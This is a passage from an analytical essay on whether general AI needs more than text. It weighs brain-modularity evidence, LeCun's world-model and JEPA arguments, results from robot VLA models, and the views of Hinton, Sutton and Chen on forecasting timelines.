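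The behavioural evidence is also mixed. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that effects depend on the task and that some have failed to replicate. In a 2002 experiment, people judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They responded faster when the movement matched the one described, such as moving the hand away for a sentence about closing a drawer. When 18 laboratories later repeated a version of this experiment under a preregistered plan, none found a reliable effect. Other findings have held up better. In six replications published in 2012, readers responded faster to pictures that matched the shape, orientation or colour a sentence implied, although the original experiments on colour had found the opposite.

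So a forecaster can't safely use the claim that human readers always simulate what they read to argue that machines need bodies. The export hypothesis is more cautious, but it is hard to refute. Casto and colleagues say that export is necessary for deep understanding but may not be sufficient, and they concede that there is no agreed way to measure depth from behaviour. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore always say that somebody's understanding of a story was shallow if the scanner shows no export, even when the person seems to understand it well.

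### Knowing a language and using it

Mitchell and Krakauer take their distinction between formal and functional competence from Mahowald and colleagues. Formal competence is command of the language itself, including its grammar and the meanings of its words. A speaker needs it to know that "a beautiful five days in New York" is grammatical but "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires knowledge, reasoning, keeping track of a situation and inferring what other people are thinking.

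Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction to counter two common mistakes: assuming that a machine that writes well must think well, and assuming that a machine that reasons badly must be a poor model of language. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on what it means to say these systems understand, calls the distinction useful whether or not one accepts the evidence from brains. That seems right, since researchers can test the two kinds of ability separately without knowing what produces them.

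Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had nearly matched people in formal English. GPT-2 already wrote grammatically, and a model trained on roughly as much language as a child might hear scored 86% on a grammar test where people score 89%. Functional competence was patchy. GPT-3 had trouble adding three-digit numbers, and models would write things like "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Current chatbots rarely make such simple mistakes. Even at the time, Mahowald and colleagues did not say that functional competence was out of reach for a system that learns from language, because people get so much of their own knowledge of the world through language.

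Casto and colleagues treat small language models as a way to study shallow understanding, to the extent that these models resemble the brain's language areas. They think the closest parallel to the whole brain is a language model with other components attached, such as a vision model, a physics engine or a logic prover. But they add that later models trained only on text can develop specialised parts of their own.

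### Whether a network grows its own parts

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that a machine that uses language as people do will need to be modular, with separate machinery for language and for everything else. Engineers could build the modules in, or the modules could emerge in training. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examined whether they emerge, reasoning that if the formal and functional mechanisms weren't separate, developers might need new designs or training methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 paper's result as "some degree of separation" and asks whether different kinds of reasoning separate as well.

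They gave six large models 46 tasks on language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer:

importance ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × *g*

Here *a* is the neuron's activation on the original problem, *a*′ is its activation on the altered one, and *g* is how fast the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one changes as the activation rises. If a neuron's activation goes from 0.2 to 0.7 and *g* is −3, swapping in the new activation should reduce the preference for 101 over 102 by about 1.5. This estimate is approximate, but it avoids running the model again for every neuron.

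For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons. They then gave these neurons the activations from the altered version while the model worked on a different task, and measured how far its accuracy fell.

| Neurons disrupted | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
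| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models with damaged language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. Models with damaged physical-reasoning neurons wrote grammatical sentences but reached the wrong conclusions.

This is strong evidence that language separates from reasoning inside a single network that nobody designed to have separate parts. "Module" is too strong a word for the other abilities, because two tasks of the same kind shared on average only 12.9% of their top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds, and the effect for social reasoning is small. Fedorenko co-wrote this study and those led by Casto, Kauf, Ivanova and Mahowald, so a replication by a group with no stake in the theory would be valuable.

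GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the split between language and everything else. This suggests that the finer divisions appear along with the ability to reason, but it doesn't show that a network needs them to reason. GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than the other models.

### Built-in systems, one network or borrowed tools

If general AI needs separate systems that training on text won't produce, larger language models should stall on unfamiliar problems about objects, places and people, and the date general AI arrives depends on how long engineers take to build and connect those systems. Mahowald and colleagues leaned toward this view when they called explicit separation "perhaps the most fail-safe path", but they gave no dates and granted that a system without modules could in principle behave the same as one with them.

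If a single network can develop what it needs in training, the brain evidence gives no reason to expect a delay. Han's results favour this possibility for reasoning that people can express in text, but the tasks didn't test perception or movement.

Attached tools are a third possibility, and many products already use them. The language model translates a question into code, and a calculator, logic prover or simulator works out the answer. How soon this leads to general AI depends partly on which tools exist. Good calculators are available, but nobody sells a program that models other people's beliefs as well as a person does. The translation is also harder than it sounds. To predict whether the puddle will reach the laptop, a physics engine needs to be given how full the mug was, which way the table slopes and where the laptop is, and the sentence contains none of this. Bar-Hillel's translator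 faced much the same problem with the toy box. Some part of the system also has to recognize that the question calls for a physics engine. Casto and colleagues don't know how the brain directs questions to the right system, and suggest that the language system either routes its output to the right place or broadcasts it everywhere.

Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from high scores alone, because one product may combine all three. A better test would be to train two networks with the same data and computation, one with built-in modules and one without, and compare them on new kinds of problems. If the network without built-in modules does as well, engineers don't have to build them. To find out whether a network needs modules at all, researchers could discourage them from forming during training and see whether its reasoning gets worse. They could also remove a system's tools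 to see how much of its ability depends on them.

Arguing from brains to machines is risky in any case. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and specialised areas may have evolved partly because they let most neurons stay inactive. Han and colleagues reply that language models specialise without this pressure to save energy, and they compare this to bats and whales evolving echolocation separately. The comparison slightly overstates the models' independence, since they learned from text written by people with modular brains. Han and colleagues also give a good counterexample to the idea that whatever all brains share must be necessary. Every human brain develops two hemispheres, yet children who lose one to surgery for epilepsy can grow up with nearly normal abilities.

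Casto and colleagues list as an open question whether machines need modules outside language for deep understanding. They define deep understanding as building a rich mental model of what the words describe, and they hypothesize that the human brain needs export to do this. A machine that built such a model of the mug and the laptop would therefore meet the definition, even if it had no separate language system to export from.

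## LeCun's forecast that human-level AI must learn from the physical world

Casto and colleagues leave open whether a machine needs separate systems for objects and places. Yann LeCun thinks it needs at least a model of the physical world and can't learn one from text. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025, after twelve years there, to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

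LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He added that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. In his view, understanding language "turns out to be easy", while understanding the real world has proved much harder.

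Researchers who called language AI-complete would not have expected this, because they thought a machine would need broad knowledge of the world before it could handle language well. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Google's James Manyika (2026) discuss LeCun's long effort to train networks to predict video. He hoped they would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He, too, was surprised that the same kind of training succeeded first with text.

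### What LeCun predicts, and for when

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It relies on a world model in the narrow sense of a program that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. A robot with such a model could predict that a laptop will stay dry if the robot moves a leaking mug to the sink. It could also search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal state.

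He objects that language models produce one token after another without such a search. In talks since 2023 he has supported this with a calculation. If each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, and errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.001, that is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. But current models often reach the right answer after long chains of reasoning, because they can correct earlier mistakes. LeCun concedes to Manyika that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he calls a primitive kind of search. He says these systems are "no longer pure LLMs". Like the octopus argument, his criticism of pure language models therefore applies only partly to what developers now build.

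LeCun has given several dates, for different events. In December 2024 he said human-level AI was several years away but not decades, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*. In Seoul the next year, he said language models "will become obsolete within five years" (The Financial News, 2025). He made his most specific prediction in an interview of 15 May 2026, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). He said the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone by early 2027, though this doesn't mean anyone will have a solution by then, according to a Chinese-language report by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網.

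LeCun disagrees with the optimists about the method more than about the date. His early-2027 prediction concerns researchers' opinions. Taken literally, it is almost certain to fail, since one prominent dissenter would refute it. A looser version could come true without being much evidence about machines, because researchers' opinions also change with funding and fashion. Scoring it would require choosing a measure in advance, such as the share of researchers who agree in a repeated survey. "Obsolete" is also too strong for what he proposes. 鉅亨網 describes a design in which language models still serve as the language interface and handle code, mathematics and paperwork.

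An earlier and more testable prediction failed. In January 2022 LeCun said that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text explained this and that a model trained on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000". Within a year, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could answer such questions. His newer example has a similar weakness. Asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many language models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. That is a real error, but if some language models avoid it, it isn't an inevitable result of how they learn.

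### A four-year-old's terabytes

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of text a model reads with the amount a child sees. A recent version appears in a Chinese report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Developers train a large model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, close to all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, the larger figure comes to

30 × 10¹² × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

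A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun concludes that we will never reach human-level AI by training on text alone. The numbers have changed a great deal since he first made this argument. The earliest row below comes from Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, the next from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and the last from Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

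| Date | Text, in bytes | What the child sees, in bytes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 2 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁴ (by age two) | 30 |
| March 2024 | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ (by age four) | 50 |
| February 2026 | 10¹⁴ | about 10¹⁴ (by age four) | about 1 |

By LeCun's 2024 estimate, young children took in far more data than language models. His newer figures make the two amounts about equal. Developers now use more text, but most of the change comes from his estimate of how much data the optic nerves carry, which he cut from 20 megabytes a second to two. He still concludes that human-level AI must learn from the physical world, but the amount of data can no longer explain what a four-year-old has that a language model lacks.

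The advantage of visual data over text could be its quality rather than its quantity. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes at LeCun's rate and learns very little from them. In the LinkedIn post that Business Today reported, LeCun wrote that video has more to teach than text "because it is more redundant". He has a point, since a network trained to predict one part of its input from another can learn nothing from pure noise. But if redundancy helps, the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

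Text is redundant too. DeepMind's estimate of 1.69 nats per token is about 0.3 bytes, so perfect compression would reduce 30 trillion tokens to roughly nine terabytes. Nobody has a comparable figure for what a child sees. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people's senses gather around a billion bits a second, while their behaviour reflects only about ten. This suggests that the brain discards most of what the eyes send it, but it doesn't show that people learn at ten bits a second.

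In a 2024 interview with LeCun, Lex Fridman suggested that language might already be a compressed form of what people have learned from the world. LeCun answered that language only approximately describes people's mental models, and that people mostly use those models without words, for example when they imagine how a bottle will look after a quarter turn. His answer is plausible for woodwork but less obviously true for law or history, and the studies of Othello and colour suggest that text contains more of the world's structure than LeCun thinks.

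People blind from birth are a harder case for the data argument, because they receive none of those 115 terabytes and are as intelligent as anyone else. They still hear through about 60,000 fibres in the two auditory nerves, and Corniani and Saal (2020) estimate that about 230,000 fibres carry touch from the skin. LeCun's current rate works out to one byte a second for each of the roughly two million fibres he assumes are in the optic nerves. At that rate, hearing and touch would supply about 17 terabytes by the age of four, less than a fifth of what he credits to text. This is a very rough estimate that leaves out the sense of where one's limbs are, but it shows that a person can become generally intelligent with much less sensory data than LeCun's comparison suggests.

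Developers can easily supply as much video as a child sees. LeCun told the Indian AI Impact Summit that people upload as much visual data to YouTube in about 30 minutes as a child takes in over four years. In 2025 Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, but it doesn't understand the world as a four-year-old does. LeCun would agree that quantity isn't enough, since his main argument is about what a network should learn to predict.

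### Predicting states instead of pixels

If you push a bottle, you can predict that it will probably fall over, but not which way. A network that predicts the next frame of a video has to predict every pixel despite the same uncertainty. If the bottle is equally likely to fall left or right, and the network is trained to minimize squared error, its best prediction is the average of the two outcomes, which shows a faint bottle on each side.

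Language models avoid this problem by giving a probability to every possible next token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs only 100,000 probabilities. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels can take about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ values, so no program can list a probability for each. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that attempts to cut video into patches and treat them as words don't work very well.

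His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It has an encoder, which turns a frame or clip *x* into a vector, and a predictor, which works only with those vectors. For a world model that takes account of an action *a*, the training penalty is

distance between Predictor(Encoder(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ) and Encoder(*x*ₜ₊₁)

The encoder can drop whatever the predictor can't predict, such as the direction of the fall or the pattern of the splash, and keep the fact that the bottle is on its side. LeCun compares this to using the gas laws to predict pressure from temperature and volume without tracking the positions of the molecules.

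A network can make perfect predictions in this task without learning anything if its encoder gives every image the same vector. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA aims to prevent it. V-JEPA 2 compares its predictions with the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder. LeWorldModel, a small model from a March 2026 paper that LeCun co-wrote, adds a penalty that forces the vectors to spread out.

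V-JEPA 2 first learned by predicting the vectors for hidden parts of videos. Its developers then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with data on the arms' movements. To control a new arm, they gave the system a picture of the goal. The system generated many short sequences of movements, predicted the vector each would lead to, and carried out the first step of the sequence whose predicted vector was closest to the goal's. It then took a new camera image and repeated the process.

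In two laboratories that supplied none of the training data, the arm succeeded in 65% to 80% of its attempts to pick up an object and put it where the picture showed. This is impressive for so little robot data. But the researchers had to supply intermediate pictures, such as one of the object already in the gripper, and they tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. The system also took about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

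鉅亨網 reports that LeWorldModel plans up to almost 50 times faster than existing methods, has only 15 million parameters, and succeeds 96% of the time on Push-T. In this task, a simulated pusher has to slide a T-shaped block onto a target. The results are good evidence that researchers can train such models stably from raw pixels, which was a problem for earlier versions. They are hardly evidence that the models would work in a kitchen, since Push-T has only one block and no gravity.

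LeCun's team has also tested whether these models can distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones. They showed an earlier version of V-JEPA pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible (for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and vanishes), and measured how far its predictions were from what happened. On one standard test, its predictions were further off for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs. On IntPhys 2, a harder test with more realistic scenes that Meta released in June 2025, the models Meta tried scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, while people did very well.

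AMI has published much less. It raised $1.03 billion, and The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that it wants to work with manufacturers, biomedical firms and robotics companies but has not said when its first world model will appear. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun promoted the company at a Paris conference in July 2026. He claimed there that its video models can spot impossible events, but Meta's models could already do roughly the same on the easier test.

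Others who believe in world models doubt that JEPA is the right kind. 蒋 describes DeepMind's Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft and then practised inside its own predictions of the game. It learned to mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Danijar Hafner, who led the project and trained the model to reproduce pixels, questions whether a system should compress the world as heavily as LeCun wants. Randall Balestriero, who works on JEPA with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether a model keeps the useful information. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum doubts that either kind of model will match human thought just by getting larger, because people also reason about causes at many levels and about other minds.

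### Robots that start from a language model

The main competitor to LeCun's approach in robotics is the vision-language-action (VLA) model. Developers start with a language model that also takes images and train it further on recordings of people operating robots. The resulting model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the red mug in the sink", and outputs movements. LeCun said in the May 2026 interview that VLA models have basically failed. He thinks they need too much data for each new task, and a robot can't undo a mistake such as breaking a mug the way a chatbot can correct a sentence.

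There is evidence that training on web data helps these models. Google's RT-2, introduced in 2023, succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32% for an earlier model without that training. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not part of its training. After training in about 100 homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had been trained there. That result comes from the company's own tests, but it is the kind of generalisation LeCun says VLA models lack.

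Independent tests gave lower scores. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried π0, the previous model, in their own laboratory. In more than 300 trials, it got about 42% of the way through its tasks on average. In a competition that year on 50 simulated household tasks, the winning team used an adapted version of π0.5 and scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks.

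Small changes in a robot's surroundings can affect its success more than the difficulty of the task. *VLATest*, a 2025 study that 鉅亨網 cites in support of LeCun, tested seven VLA models in many generated scenes and found that success fell sharply when the lighting changed or the camera moved. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that models that succeeded 95% of the time on a popular set of simulated tasks fell below 30% after modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position.

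The same study found that the models often ignored their instructions altogether. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes models that kept reaching for the usual place after researchers replaced the target object with something irrelevant, and did the same when the instruction was gibberish. Models that scored above 90% on the original tasks scored zero on some of the altered ones.

On any theory, a system that behaves the same whatever you ask it to do has not understood the request. But the tests don't show that VLA models can't learn to follow instructions. In the original tasks, the arrangement of objects usually indicated the task, so the models could ignore the words and still do well in training, much as Xie and Alanwar's robot model ignored its visual tag. More varied training might fix much of this, as it did for the networks that learned taxi routes. Sensitivity to the camera's position isn't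 specific to models built on language, since V-JEPA 2 has it too.

Two later results complicate LeCun's verdict. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that letting a VLA model learn from its own attempts and from people's corrections roughly halved its failures on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. In February 2026 Nvidia researchers described DreamZero, a robot model built on a video generator. It predicts future frames and movements together, and they report that it generalised to new tasks and places more than twice as well as the best VLA models. If that result holds, LeCun is right that predicting the future helps a robot, but he was wrong to tell the summit in India that developers should abandon generative methods for the physical world.

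### Hinton and Sutton

Hinton believes that language models already understand what they say. He argues that predicting the next word well requires understanding, and that the models understand much as people do, by turning words into features and letting the features interact. In a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he described a puzzle adapted from one suggested to him by Hector Levesque, who invented the Winograd schemas. The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. What should the owner do if he wants all the rooms white in two years? GPT-4 answered that he should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

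LeCun thinks people are too easily impressed by such answers. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). That is a good reason to distrust a pleasant conversation, and Bender and Koller made much the same point about their islander. The objection is weaker for the paint puzzle, because it has a right answer that depends on what happens to the rooms over time.

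In May 2023 Hinton estimated, "without much confidence", that machines would become smarter than people in five to 20 years, down from his earlier estimate of 30 to 50. The claim that language models understand isn't enough to support this forecast, since a system could understand language and still lack something else. Another of his reasons is that copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned by averaging their parameters, which people can't do. He accepts that seeing and handling objects would make it easier for a model to learn about space, but he thinks it can learn a surprising amount from language alone.

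Richard Sutton agrees with LeCun that language models are a dead end, but for a different reason. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that because the model has no goal, nothing in the world can show that one of its replies was better than another, whereas an animal acts, sees the result and adjusts. Sutton said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

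Sutton thinks watching a million hours of video isn't enough either, because the viewer never finds out what its own actions would have done. LeCun partly agrees. He tells Manyika that babies of around eight months throw toys off the high chair and watch them fall, and he treats this as an experiment to check that gravity applies to everything. He also wants machines to try the actions whose results they are least sure of. But he expects a system to learn mostly by observation and to need relatively few actions of its own, as with V-JEPA 2 and its 62 hours of robot recordings.

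Sutton's objection to language models has become weaker since developers began training them on tasks whose outcomes a program can check. A model that writes code, runs it and gets a reward when the tests pass has a goal and gets feedback on its actions. Sutton can reply that this learning stops when the developers release the model, while a squirrel keeps learning all its life. In talks over the years, he has given about a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, so he doesn't forecast a very distant date either, even though he thinks language models are a dead end.

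### Has it already happened?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego. They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and point out that no human can do everything well. They argue that current language models already meet this standard, which would settle the forecasting question, and cite the models' success in Turing tests, mathematics competitions and work with experts.

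Chen and his colleagues reply directly to LeCun's kind of objection. To have a world model, they say, a system only needs to predict what would happen if things were different, and a language model can predict what happens if you drop a glass or a pillow on a tiled floor. This requirement is much weaker than LeCun's, and a system can easily meet it without meeting his. LeCun's world model has to make predictions good enough to choose actions, so it must predict how far the glass can lean over the edge before it falls.

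They also deny that intelligence needs a body. We would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and Stephen Hawking remained a great physicist when he could communicate only through a speech synthesiser. But Hawking grew up with a healthy body and fell ill at about 21, so his example shows that someone can *use* general intelligence with almost no movement, not that he could have acquired it that way. Children born with severe spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence that intelligence can develop with little movement. Many never crawl or walk, and their muscles are too weak for much of the handling of objects that other babies do, yet their intelligence is generally normal. They do see, hear and move a little, so they don't show that a mind could develop from text alone.

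Many AI researchers seemed to disagree with the comment's conclusion a year before it appeared. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

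Newspapers often cited this result as evidence that experts reject language models, and it lends some support to LeCun's prediction about opinions. But the wording doesn't mention text, bodies or the physical world. Someone who gave this answer could agree with LeCun, Sutton or Davis, or think that general AI needs just one more good idea and is five years away. "Current AI approaches" is also ambiguous, since developers had only just begun to train models heavily on reasoning tasks. The survey doesn't give a date for general AI either, because it is about whether one method will succeed.

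### Text, pictures and bodies

People who cite LeCun often conflate the claims that text is not enough for human-level AI, that today's models learn only from text, and that a machine needs a body. The evidence for each claim is very different.

Some abilities clearly require more than text. A machine can't find the red mug without some kind of camera, and no description of a grip replaces practice with a hand. It is much less clear that reasoning in words about physical things requires more than text. The example of the table and the moving object is a reason for caution, because LeCun was confident that no text could teach something that a text-trained model soon learned.

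Today's leading models learn from more than text. *From language models to world models*, an article by CNIL, the French data protection authority, notes that models able to interpret images, sound and video came onto the market in 2024. It adds that these models capture some aspects of how the physical world works but still reason about it inconsistently. In March 2024 LeCun dismissed such added abilities as "basically hacks", partly because developers had not trained those models on video. Some developers have done so since. His comparison between 90 terabytes of text and a child's eyesight therefore applies to text-only models, which the leading companies have largely stopped building. His case against their current models depends on a separate engineering claim, that breaking pictures and video into tokens won't work. The robot results so far support that claim only in part.

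LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated. He doesn't claim that a machine needs a body. A system trained entirely on video and simulations would satisfy him if it could predict the results of actions and use those predictions to plan.

A forecaster who relies on LeCun has to say whether general AI includes physical skill, because most of his evidence is about robots, cars and what a cat can do. If general AI must be able to clear a dinner table in an unfamiliar house, this evidence is directly relevant, and the success rates above suggest that robots had some way to go in 2025 and early 2026. If it only has to match people at work done on a computer, robots' trouble with housework matters only if the same missing ability also limits computer work. LeCun thinks it does, because a software agent also has to foresee what its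 actions will do. But software agents improved quickly while household robots remained unreliable, so the two kinds of ability can at least develop separately.

Existing forecasts differ on whether general AI must have physical abilities. Metaculus's "weakly general" AI question doesn't require a robot, but its stricter question requires one to assemble a complicated model car, so a delay in robotics would delay the answer even if machines could do everything else. METR's time horizon mostly covers software tasks, and Chen and his colleagues deliberately exclude physical ability. The Decoder summarises OpenAI's definition as AI that can handle most human jobs, so whether it requires physical ability depends on how one counts jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

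Physical skill doesn't explain all the disagreement. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Both questions include physical work, and an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap between the median dates comes from the wording alone.
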